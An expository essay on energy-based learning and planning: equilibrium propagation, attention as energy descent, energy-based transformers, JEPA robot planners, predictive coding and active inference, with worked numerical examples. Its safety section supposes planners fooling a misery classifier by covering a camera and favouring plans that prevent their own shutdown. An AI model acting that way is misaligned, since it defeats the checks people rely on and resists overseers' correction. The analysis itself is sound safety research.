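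In a one-unit example, the energy is ½*x*² − *θx*, the target is 3 and the loss is ½(*x* − 3)². If *θ* is 2, the unit settles at 2. A nudge toward the target with *β* = 0.1 moves it to 2.3/1.1, or about 2.091. The derivative of the energy with respect to *θ* is −*x*, so the estimated gradient is −0.091/0.1, or about −0.91, while the true gradient is −1. A second nudge with *β* = −0.1 moves the unit to about 1.889, and comparing the two nudged states gives an estimate of about −1.01. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) explains that the two-sided estimate is more accurate because its error shrinks with the square of *β*.

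In many such networks, updating a connection requires only the activity at its two ends before and after the nudge, so the rule looks Hebbian. For small nudges, however, it follows the gradient of an ordinary loss. (Predictive coding uses a similar settling process, with an energy made of prediction errors.) *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied the rule to models of physical hardware, including coupled oscillators. Such a device would settle through its own physical dynamics, and an engineer would find no separate backward pass carrying error signals, even though the device was reducing a loss.

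### Attention and energy-based transformers

Hopfield's original network stores few patterns for its size. Modern versions use the energy

*E*(*s*) = −(*F*(*ξ*¹·*s*) + *F*(*ξ*²·*s*) + …),

where *ξ*¹, *ξ*² and so on are the stored patterns. If *F* is a square, the number of random patterns that *N* units can hold grows roughly in proportion to *N*. The calculation by Montanari and colleagues implies that with a cube it grows in proportion to *N*².

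A related energy leads to *attention*, the operation by which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from different parts of its input. Let

*E*(*x*) = ½*x*·*x* − log(exp(*ξ*¹·*x*) + exp(*ξ*²·*x*) + …).

One gradient step of size 1 replaces *x* with a weighted average of the patterns, where each pattern *ξ* has a weight proportional to exp(*ξ*·*x*). Attention computes the same kind of average. With patterns (2, 0) and (0, 2), the point (1.5, 0.5) moves to about (1.76, 0.24), and repeated steps bring it to about (1.96, 0.04), close to the first pattern. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) derives standard attention as a special case of gradient descent on an energy.

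This doesn't make a whole language model an energy minimizer. A transformer layer takes one step, and the next layer usually has different weights and so a different energy. *NRGPT* (2025) modifies the design so that running the model moves pieces of text around a single energy landscape. It proves that this movement becomes gradient descent under certain conditions, but those conditions didn't necessarily produce the best models. If transformers worked well because they descend an energy, one would expect those conditions to produce the best models.

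*Energy-based transformers* do search at run time. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a transformer to output a single energy *E*(*x*, *ŷ*) for a context *x* and a candidate answer *ŷ*. The model starts from a random answer and improves it by repeating

*ŷ* ← *ŷ* − *α*∇*E*(*x*, *ŷ*),

where the gradient is with respect to the answer and *α* is the step size. For text, *ŷ* is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Training compares the final answer with the correct one and sends the error back through all the steps, so it shapes the energy until descending it leads to good answers. This avoids having to raise the energy of every wrong answer separately, which becomes hopeless when there are very many of them.

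The energy-based models improved at a rate up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's as data, model size or computation increased. Extra run-time computation improved their language predictions by up to 29%, while the standard transformer could not use more computation on a single word. The comparison is a bit unfair to current language models, which use extra computation by writing out intermediate steps. Gladstone and colleagues' models were too small to benefit from that, and were trained on about a thousandth as much data as a modern system.

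The usefulness of the search also depended on how the model was trained, because a learned energy is a reliable guide only in the regions that training has shaped. On one test, longer search combined with picking the lowest-energy answer improved the score by 18.7%. Without randomized step sizes during training, the gain fell to 0.2%, and longer search alone made the results slightly worse.

An energy-based transformer explicitly computes an internal score, called the energy, and searches for answers that lower it, so it nearly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. But it can lower the energy only by changing its answer. If the context describes a house fire, the search looks for the most likely next words and can't select for outcomes in which the fire goes out.

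### Planning with an energy

Turning this kind of search into a planner takes a small change. A predictor looks for the answer *ŷ* that minimizes *E*(*x*, *ŷ*). A planner looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a_T* that minimize

*C*(*F*(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a_T*)),

where *F* is a *world model*, which predicts the state of the world after those actions, and *C* is the cost of that state. The search now varies actions, and the energy depends on predicted world states. The predicted state has to follow from the actions. If the search could adjust it freely, it would find a perfect imaginary outcome and do nothing to bring it about.

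Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed building autonomous machines around this kind of planning, and Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, summarize the main ideas. The robot system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses a simple version. One network, the encoder, turns camera images into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. A second network predicts the next embedding from the current one, the arm's position and an action. Given a photograph of the goal, the planner minimizes

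‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a_T*; *s*, *z*) − *z_g*‖₁,

where *P* is the predicted embedding after *T* actions, *s* is the arm's position, *z* and *z_g* are the embeddings of the current image and the goal, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest energy, samples again around them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again. If someone pushes the arm off course, the next plan starts from the new position and still heads for the goal, so this is outcome-directed behaviour.

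The second network learned from about 62 hours of robot video with no rewards or task labels. In reaching tasks in two labs absent from the training data, the arm came within 4 cm of its goal position. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates full images, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) scaled up the predictor to 8 billion parameters and trained it on data from 12 types of robot. Given a single photograph of the finished task, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. A model that follows written instructions managed 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks, though differences in training make this only a rough comparison. In simulation, prediction error fell predictably as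 training computation increased, but some abilities appeared late. For example, no model could push an object toward a target until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, after which models of several sizes began to succeed. The planning rule was the same throughout, so a better world model was enough to let the planner achieve new outcomes.

Longer tasks need plans at several time scales. In *H-JEPA* (2026), upper levels choose subgoals for lower levels to reach. This worked better than planning at one level and took less computation. Its developers have not yet tested it on a physical robot that replans as it goes.

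### Whether a readable cost is safer

With a designed cost function, developers don't have to infer the system's goal from its behaviour, as they do with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In V-JEPA 2, they can read the formula, set how many steps ahead the planner looks, and change the goal by swapping the photograph that specifies it.

But the formula measures distance between embeddings, and training determines what those distances mean. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, warn that the resulting cost may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal of the task. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, describes a simulated task in which pushing a cup too hard tips it over permanently. Three standard training methods mixed tipped and upright cups in the embedding space. When the goal was forty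 steps away, planners using these embeddings failed in 38–52% of trials, mostly because of irreversible events. In a similar task with a cliff, they failed in 41–76%.

Hu's remedy is a distance with a direction,

*d*(*x* → *y*) = the sum of max(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*, 0) over all coordinates *i*.

If an upright cup has the embedding (2, 3) and a tipped one (1, 0), going from upright to tipped costs 0 and going back costs 4. Training pulls each state toward the states that follow it in the data. A tipped cup never becomes upright in the data, so the return distance grows without anyone labelling the event as bad. The planner minimizes the sum of the distances in both directions, and its failure rate in the cup and cliff tasks stayed near zero. That sum is just the ordinary sum of absolute differences, the same formula that V-JEPA 2 uses. So two planners can have the same readable cost and treat a broken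 cup very differently. (These were tiny simulated worlds, and a large change can be reversible and still be harmful.)

Search also tends to find the places where the world model is wrong. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus an error *ε*, so that

−∇*C*(predicted) = −∇*C*(true) + ∇*ε*.

Each step that lowers the predicted cost can therefore improve the plan or make the model underestimate the plan's cost by more. One test of this carried out an H-JEPA planner's plans in a simulated maze, starting from 720 saved states. The actual distance from the subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of search but was 23.4 after 90 steps, even though the predicted distance kept falling. The model picked the best of eight heavily optimized plans 12.0% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

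Liu and colleagues got better results with less optimization. They trained a second network to propose plans like those in recorded data, and used the world model only to choose among them. Picking the best of 100 proposals left a distance of 20.2, lower than with any amount of gradient search they tried. This is also encouraging for safety, because a planner limited to familiar kinds of plan is less likely to produce a bizarre one. However, a learned network now determines which plans the readable cost scores. Even with the original planner, reading the cost was not enough to predict behaviour. Across three runs of 50 tasks, with the same model and starting positions, 48% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, depending on the random initial actions.

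The planner may also overlook unlikely harms that an expected-utility maximizer would count, which could make it more dangerous. The world models in V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA predict a single future and are trained to minimize absolute error. The best single guess under that penalty is the median, so a 10% chance that a cup tips over may not show up in the prediction. An expected-utility maximizer would count a tenth of the cup's value as an expected loss.

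LeCun's full proposal goes beyond goal photographs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a fixed *intrinsic cost* that would measure immediate discomfort, including damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints. A trainable *critic* would predict future values of this cost, and the agent would try to keep the cost low over the long run. An agent like this has stable preferences, a long horizon and explicit plans, so it satisfies the main premises of the expected-utility arguments more clearly than most systems trained by reinforcement learning. If damage to itself counts as a cost, it has a reason to protect itself even without a further goal.

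The designers could easily write "don't push the arm past this line" as a formula, but not "don't make anyone miserable." To include a concern for people, they would probably have to train a classifier to recognize misery. The planner would then search for actions that lower the classifier's output, including ones that only fool it, such as covering the camera. The critic adds a second learned judgement, which has to generalize to situations new to both it and the designers. Making the intrinsic cost immutable prevents it from drifting but also preserves any mistake in it.

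A designed cost therefore seems safer for narrow tasks with short horizons, where people can check most of what the planner might do. V-JEPA 2's robot won't try to stop anyone from switching it off, mainly because its action predictor learned from four-second clips of a robot arm, which show very little of how people respond to a robot. If its world model could predict being switched off, the same formula would favour plans that prevent it whenever that brought the goal closer, unless the designers added a term penalising such plans.

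## Predictive coding

Predictive coding networks also settle by lowering an energy, but their energy consists entirely of prediction errors. They come from *predictive processing*, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own input. On this view, higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the signals sent back up are mainly errors. Someone walking into their own kitchen has small prediction errors unless something unexpected is there, such as a dog on the table. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, cite recordings in which neural activity during perceptual decisions resembles these errors.

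This description sounds quite unlike minimizing a loss. The equations look much more like it.

### Rao and Ballard's network

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a predictive coding network as a model of visual cortex. Its bottom layer holds the image. The activity of each higher layer, passed through a set of weights, gives a prediction of the activity in the layer below. Separate error units hold the difference between the two. The network processes each image in two phases:

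1. **Settling.** The weights stay fixed while the activities change. Each unit moves toward the value predicted from above, and also in whichever direction reduces the errors in the layer below.
2. **Learning.** Once the activities stop changing, each weight changes in proportion to the error at its lower end times the activity at its upper end.

The learning step looks Hebbian because it multiplies two quantities available at the connection, though one of them is an error. If *xₗ* is the activity of layer *l* and *μₗ* is the prediction for it, with the image as layer 0, the energy is

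*E* = ‖*x*₀ − *μ*₀‖²/(2*σ*₀²) + ‖*x*₁ − *μ*₁‖²/(2*σ*₁²) + …

Here *σₗ*² is the assumed variance of the errors in layer *l*. Its inverse is the *precision*, so an error of a given size raises the energy more in a layer with higher precision. Settling follows the negative gradient of *E* with respect to the activities, and learning follows it with respect to the weights. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, 2026) gives both gradients for equal precisions.

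Suppose a single unit estimates the temperature of a room. The layer above predicts 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer reads 25 with a variance of 1. If the estimate is *x*, the energy is (*x* − 20)²/8 + (25 − *x*)²/2, and the estimate changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −(*x* − 20)/4 + (25 − *x*).

Starting from 20, the estimate rises until it reaches 24, where the two terms are −1 and +1 and cancel. The energy falls from 12.5 to 2.5. The final estimate is the average of 20 and 25, weighted by their precisions of 1/4 and 1. With a worse thermometer, whose variance is 16, the estimate would settle at 21. Learning then moves the prior prediction of 20 a little toward the settled estimate. If the thermometer reads 25 every day, the prior eventually reaches 25 and both errors become zero.

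### Variational free energy

The energy is a special case of a more general quantity from statistics. Let *o* be an observation, *s* a possible hidden state of the world, *p*(*s*, *o*) the model's joint probability for the two, and *q*(*s*) the current beliefs about the state. The *variational free energy* is

*F* = ⟨−log *p*(*s*, *o*)⟩ − *H*(*q*),

where the angle brackets mean the average over *q*. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, labels the two terms energy and entropy. The energy term is high if the beliefs favour states that fit badly with the observation or were improbable to begin with. The entropy *H*(*q*) measures how spread out the beliefs are. Subtracting it penalizes beliefs that are more definite than the model justifies.

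The same quantity can be written as

*F* = −log *p*(*o*) + KL(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)).

The first term is the *surprise*, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the beliefs are from the correct ones given the observation. It is never negative, so *F* is an upper bound on the surprise. The bound is useful because computing *p*(*o*) directly means adding up the joint probability of the observation and each possible hidden state, which is usually impractical.

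Suppose someone finds the grass wet. Their model gives rain a 30% chance, and wet grass a 90% chance after rain and 20% otherwise. The total probability of wet grass is 0.41, so the surprise is about 0.892. If they believe there is a 50% chance that it rained, *F* is about 0.945. Perception changes *q*, and raising that chance to the correct figure of 66% lowers *F* to 0.892. *F* can then fall further only through learning, which changes *p*, for instance by making rain more likely in general.

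Predictive coding networks usually keep a single best value for each unit instead of a full distribution, which makes the entropy constant. If the model's distributions are normal with fixed variances, −log *p*(*s*, *o*) equals the precision-weighted squared errors plus a constant, so *E* and *F* differ only by a constant.

### When the updates match backpropagation

Whittington and Bogacz adapted the network to supervised learning by putting the input at the top and the correct answer at the bottom. Predictions then run from input to output, as in an ordinary network. During training, the input and answer stay fixed while the activity in the layers between them settles.

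Predictive coding can change weights in a different direction from backpropagation. One example is a network with an input of 1, one hidden unit and one output, with both weights equal to 1 and a target of 2. An ordinary network would output 1, and backpropagation would change the weights in the direction (1, 1). In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit settles at 1.5, halfway between the value predicted from the input, 1, and the value that would correctly predict the target, 2. This leaves an error of 0.5 at both the hidden unit and the output. The first weight changes by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, a direction about 11 degrees away from backpropagation's.

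Is this still gradient descent on some function of the weights alone? For linear networks it is. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, use the fact that the energy left after settling equals the ordinary squared-error loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights. In the example it is

*E*\* = ½(2 − *w*₁*w*₂)²/(1 + *w*₂²),

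and its negative gradient at (1, 1) is exactly (0.5, 0.75). This function is zero for the same weights as the ordinary loss, but it slopes differently on the way there.

The factor approaches 1 in suitably scaled networks that are much wider than they are deep, so the updates approach those of backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues proved this for linear networks and found close agreement in convolutional networks and small transformers, as long as the activities seemed to have settled. They trained each model for only 100 steps, partly because the activities in the deepest ones took up to 100,000 steps to settle.

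Predictive coding can match backpropagation in other ways. Whittington and Bogacz showed that its updates converge to backpropagation's for certain parameters, and *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extended the approximation well beyond simple layered networks. One method holds every prediction at its value from an initial forward pass while the errors settle. In the example, the output error then stays at 1, the hidden error also becomes 1, and both weights change by 1, as in backpropagation. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021) calls the two algorithmically equivalent when predictions are held fixed, which raises the question of why anyone should consider predictive coding more biologically plausible.

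Another method pushes the output only slightly toward the target, for example by fixing it at 1.01 instead of 2. As the push becomes smaller, the update (divided by the size of the push) approaches the negative gradient of the loss divided by 1 + *w*₂². That rule fails the symmetry test, because its cross-derivatives at (1, 1) are −0.5 and 0, but it still lowers the loss, because dividing the gradient by a positive number doesn't change its direction. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, warn that fixing the outputs in this way does not generally minimize any objective. They instead add a small multiple of the loss to the energy, as in equilibrium propagation, which gives the true gradient as that multiple approaches zero.

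### Settling before learning

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) presents the mismatch with backpropagation as an advantage. Earlier work had matched backpropagation by making the signal from the correct answer extremely weak or brief, so that the activities hardly changed. Without that restriction, the network first finds activities that would produce a better answer, then changes its weights to make those activities more likely. Song and colleagues call this *prospective configuration*.

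Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all weights and predictions start at 1. The correct predictions are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the predicted sound to 0.81 but also lowers the predicted smell to 0.90, because both predictions depend on the same hidden unit.

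In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at 2/3. This leaves the smell underpredicted, so the weight to the smell grows, which offsets most of the drop in the predicted smell. After one step, the predicted sound is 0.92 and the predicted smell is 0.99. Relative to the correction in the sound, backpropagation reduces the predicted smell more than three times as much as predictive coding does.

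Song and colleagues found less interference of this kind in larger simulated networks too, and a 15-layer network learned an image task faster with predictive coding than with backpropagation. Predictive coding also did better when networks learned from one example at a time, from few examples, or from several tasks in turn.

It is doubtful whether these advantages hold in large systems. Innocenti and colleagues argue that predictive coding's known speed advantage in escaping flat regions of the loss depends on a setup that becomes unstable as networks grow wider and deeper. In *ePC*, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) found that the settings that worked best on standard image benchmarks consistently approximated backpropagation.

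### Depth and scale

Standard predictive coding networks perform worse as they grow beyond about seven layers, and Goemaere and colleagues traced this to how computers simulate settling. The output error moves back one layer per step and is multiplied each time by the step size, commonly between 0.01 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the first signal to arrive eight layers back is a hundred-millionth of its original size. Adding a number that small to an activity near 1 changes nothing in 32-bit arithmetic, so the early layers may not train.

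On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard predictive coding fell from 86.7% with five layers to 76.4% with nine. An 18-layer network reached only 53.7% in an earlier benchmark, while backpropagation reached 92.4%. Goemaere and colleagues changed the procedure so that it adjusts the errors directly instead of the activities. The new procedure reaches the same settled state, and it raised the 18-layer network's accuracy to 92.2%. But it sends signals back with the same derivative calculation that backpropagation uses, so the settling is no longer local.

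In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley kept the settling local and rescaled the layers instead. They trained networks of up to 128 layers, reaching about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89% on simple pictures of clothing. Both tasks are easy, and the thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still described training networks of ten or more layers on data sets like ImageNet as the main challenge.

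In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues used predictive coding to train a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet. Its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 67.7% for the same network trained with backpropagation. The correct answer was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, join a few layers into a loop instead of stacking them, so that errors travel only a short distance, and use longer settling in place of greater depth. One version settles several times in a row, each time receiving its previous answer as an extra input. It solved 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, while a network ten times larger that settled only once solved 97%. Salvatori and Forasassi also trained a small language model, which matched a similar looped network trained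 by a more standard method. Its text data sets were the largest any predictive coding network had learned from, though tiny by the standards of current language models.

Predictive coding has nearly caught up with backpropagation on mid-sized image tasks, but it remains slower on ordinary chips. Innocenti and colleagues cite an estimate that it becomes about as fast only when the number of settling steps is close to the number of layers. Its supporters hope for analog hardware that would settle physically, so that the settling would not have to be simulated.

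### What the energy ranks

Predictive coding is training-level optimization, even though its updates are local. Its main versions follow, at least approximately, the gradient of the settled energy or of the ordinary loss, and engineers chose the loss before they chose the learning rule. Fayyazi and colleagues point out that once a network has settled, the error in each layer is just the output error carried back through the layers in between. They replaced the separate layer errors with a central signal computed from the output, and networks trained this way did about as well on simple image tasks.

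Settling is also run-time optimization, but the amount of search varies. In a trained classifier whose output is not fixed, one forward pass makes every layer equal to its prediction, so the energy is zero and no search is needed. Rao and Ballard's network has to search for the higher-level activities that explain the image it receives. The looped Sudoku network also has to search, and it solved harder puzzles by running more settling steps than it had used in training.

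Even there, the energy measures only whether the layers agree with one another, not whether the Sudoku is right. Salvatori and Forasassi proved that their basic looped network has a single zero-energy state for each input. If it settles on a wrong solution, that solution has zero energy too. Training has to ensure that the state in which the layers agree is a correct solution. An energy-based transformer, by contrast, learns an energy that scores candidate answers.

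In all these networks, the energy ranks beliefs or internal activities rather than states of the world. When the thermometer reads 25 and the prior is 20, the network can lower its energy by revising the estimate or the prior. It can't cool the room, and its energy doesn't favour a cooler room over a more accurate estimate. A network that only perceives and learns has no preferences over outcomes, no planning horizon and no plans for changing the world, so the expected-utility arguments don't apply to it. Active inference changes this by adding actions.

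This reassurance doesn't apply to every system trained with predictive coding. Engineers could use predictive coding instead of backpropagation to compute the updates for a policy trained to earn reward. The two methods give similar gradients in many networks, so the policy would probably acquire much the same goals either way.

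## Active inference

Active inference adds action to predictive coding. In the earlier example, the thermometer read 25 degrees, the prior was 20, and the network could only revise its beliefs. If it could also run an air conditioner, it could cool the room until the thermometer read 20, which would lower the energy to zero without changing the prior. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the theory, proposed that brains reduce their prediction errors both by revising beliefs and by acting.

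### Making a prediction true

*The Problems with Prediction*, an essay on how much predictive processing can explain, describes how this might work for a simple movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The arm is still down, so there is an error. The brain would ordinarily revise its prediction, but here it gives the error a very low precision, so the prediction stands and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. A walk to the cafeteria would work the same way, with predictions of the sights and sounds along the route.

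A prediction that an agent acts on and doesn't revise therefore functions as a goal. Learning must not change this prediction, because if the prior rose to 25 degrees, the network would no longer act to lower the temperature. The essay also notes that treating goals as predictions blurs the difference between what is probable and what is valuable. A lost hiker, for example, expects another cold night but wants to be rescued. Computer models of active inference usually avoid this confusion by giving the agent two distributions, one for the outcomes it expects from a plan and one for the outcomes it prefers.

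### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that an animal acting to reduce surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in a dialogue, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise means improbability under the agent's own model. An animal whose model predicts light, food and company will find a dark room surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves presumably have models that predict darkness.

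Suppose an agent's model assigns an 80% probability to light at any moment and 20% to darkness. The surprise is −log 0.8 = 0.22 for a moment of light and −log 0.2 = 1.61 for a moment of darkness. A permanently dark room is perfectly regular, but this agent's surprise there is 1.61 at every moment.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* concludes that the dark-room problem is just a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". This answers the objection as stated, but only by putting the animal's preferences into its model, without explaining how they got there. It also doesn't explain play or exploration, since an agent that only avoids surprise has no obvious reason to try anything new.

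### Expected free energy

An agent can't compute its surprise at observations it hasn't made yet. When it plans, it scores each possible sequence of actions by its *expected free energy*, *G*, and favours sequences with low scores. In the version that Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use, the score for each future step is

*G* = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

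- **Risk** is KL(*Q*(*s*) ‖ *C*(*s*)), the divergence between the states the agent predicts under the plan, *Q*, and the states it prefers, *C*.
- **Ambiguity** is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew which state it was in. An instrument that shows one of two readings at random adds log 2, or 0.69. A reliable instrument adds nothing.
- **Novelty** is the expected gain in information about the agent's own model, such as what its actions do. Pressing an untried button has high novelty, and pressing it for the hundredth time has almost none.

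An agent's preferences enter the model only through *C*, which the designers have to set in advance because these agents generally can't learn what they ought to do. Torresan and colleagues write that this step "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Concentrating the preference on one final state is like rewarding the agent only at the end of a task, and adding intermediate goals is like rewarding progress along the way.

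The experiments compared four kinds of preference on a nine-tile grid, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Agents with a precise goal for each step all succeeded from the eighth episode onward, but they learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents with only the final goal did worse and sometimes scored failing plans above successful ones.

This happened because of how the risk term treats uncertainty. Suppose the preference is 92% for the goal tile and 1% for each of the other eight. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move first passes through three other tiles, each with a risk of 4.61, so its total is about 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried another plan and considers every tile equally likely at every step, each of the four steps has a risk of 1.91. The total is then 7.6, so the agent scores the second plan better because it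 doesn't know where that plan leads.

Torresan and colleagues describe this preference for plans with uncertain predictions as an extra drive to explore, and trying such a plan does teach the agent where it leads. Another part of their scheme penalizes these plans, but the penalty did not fully cancel the preference. The preference is harmless in a small grid, but elsewhere uncertainty would be a strange reason to choose a plan.

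### A lottery that beats both its outcomes

When the agent can see the state directly and already knows how its actions work, only risk is left. Return to the agent that prefers light 80% of the time and darkness 20%, and let it choose between lamps. If a lamp works with probability *p*, its risk is

*p* log(*p*/0.8) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/0.2).

| Lamp | Risk |
|---|---|
| Always works | 0.22 |
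| Never works | 1.61 |
| Works 80% of the time | 0 |

The agent prefers the unreliable lamp to the perfect one, even though it prefers light to darkness. This violates expected utility theory, because under the independence axiom a lottery can't be better than both of its outcomes.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) splits risk into two terms, the expected surprise under *C* minus the entropy of the predicted states. This split shows where the violation comes from. For the unreliable lamp, the expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. This term is an ordinary expected utility with its sign reversed, and by itself it would favour the perfect lamp. But the unreliable lamp's unpredictability also gives it an entropy of 0.50, which cancels the expected surprise.

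Redescribing the outcomes, as with the parent's coin toss, would rescue expected utility only in a trivial sense.

The violation can also cost the agent money. Suppose the draw has happened and the lamp is on for the night. Certain light now has a risk of 0.22, and a fresh draw has a risk of 0, so an agent that replans at this point would pay a penny for another draw. It would pay again after that draw, whatever the result. It could avoid these payments by committing to its first draw.

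The problem shrinks as the agent's preferences get sharper. Da Costa and colleagues set *C*(*s*) proportional to exp(*βR*(*s*)), where *R* is a reward and *β* controls how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. Doubling *β* squares the odds, so a preference of 4 to 1 for light becomes 16 to 1. The perfect lamp then has a risk of 0.06 and the 80% lamp 0.11, so the agent chooses the perfect one. Da Costa and colleagues proved that as *β* goes to infinity, the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy also maximize expected reward. If several sequences tie on expected reward, the agent takes the one whose future states are most spread out.

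How the agent chooses its next action also affects whether it maximizes reward. The standard method weights each action by the sum of exp(−*G*) over all plans that start with it, so plans with lower *G* count for more. Suppose going left opens one plan with *G* = 1, and going right opens three plans with *G* = 1.5 each. Left gets a weight of 0.37 and right gets 0.67, so the agent goes right even though the best plan starts with going left. Da Costa and colleagues show that this method is guaranteed to maximize reward only when the agent looks one step ahead. A recursive version, called *sophisticated inference*, assumes that the agent will also choose well at each later step, and it maximizes reward over any finite horizon. How far an active inference agent departs from expected utility therefore depends largely on settings that its designers choose.

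### A convex Markov decision process

A policy can be described by how often it leads to each situation. Let *qₜ*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that an agent is in state *s* at step *t* and takes action *a*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, proved that expected free energy has one extra term. Apart from a constant, it equals

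Σ *ℓ*(*s*, *a*) *qₜ*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *H*(*ρₜ*),

where *ℓ* is a fixed cost, *ρₜ* is the distribution over states at step *t*, and *H* is its entropy.

The proof has three steps:

1. Each allowed set of probabilities *q* corresponds to exactly one policy, because dividing *qₜ*(*s*, *a*) by the total probability of *s* gives the chance that the agent takes *a* there. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing *q*.
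2. The allowed sets are convex, which means that any average of two of them is also allowed. The only constraint is that the probability of arriving in a state equals the total probability of the moves that lead there, and averaging preserves this.
3. The cost term is linear in *q* as long as the model and preferences stay fixed. Negative entropy is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the sum is convex too.

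In the lamp example, the risk is convex in *p*. It falls from 1.61 at *p* = 0 to zero at *p* = 0.8, then rises to 0.22 at *p* = 1, so an agent that minimizes it randomizes. An expected-utility maximizer never needs to randomize, because its score is linear in *p* and a linear function always has an optimum at one end of the range. Convexity also means that any local minimum is a global one, so repeated small improvements can reach the best policy.

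Milosevic and colleagues compute that policy by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. In each round, the reward for a state is the log of the agent's preference for it minus the log of how often the current policy visits it, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, if the agent is in the light half the time, the reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for light and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for darkness, so the agent shifts toward light. At 95% light, the rewards are −0.17 and 1.39, so it shifts back toward darkness. The rewards are equal at 80% light. After *K* rounds, the gap to the best possible score is at most proportional to 1/*K*.

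On a 5 × 5 grid, the resulting agent spread itself across many tiles, whereas a reinforcement learner went straight to the goal. On a larger grid with slippery floors, the active inference agent learned an accurate model faster than the alternatives. The reinforcement learner hardly learned at all, but that comparison is not very informative, because the preferences in this test were uniform and the learner had nothing to pursue.

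The theorem assumes that the model doesn't change. In practice, an agent updates its model from data its own policy produced, and the new model changes the policy. Milosevic and colleagues proved that, if these changes are smooth enough, there is a policy that this cycle leaves unchanged, but they did not prove that the agent reaches it.

### Is this different from reinforcement learning?

Some supporters of active inference hold that it includes expected utility as a special case. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines their examples. In one, an agent in a T-shaped maze gets 1 for entering the correct arm and −1 for entering the wrong one, and can't leave the arm it enters. A sign elsewhere in the maze shows which arm is correct. Guessing gives 0 on average, while reading the sign first gives 1, so an expected-utility maximizer also reads the sign, contrary to supporters'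 argument that it would be indifferent to it.

In a second version, the agent can correct a mistake. Guessing gives a total of either 0 or 2, and reading the sign gives 1. An agent that values reward linearly is now indifferent between them, but one with diminishing returns prefers to read the sign. If utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and reading the sign has a utility of 1. So expected utility already gives an agent reason to seek information that helps it get something else. Active inference adds a reason to seek information even when it doesn't help the agent get anything else.

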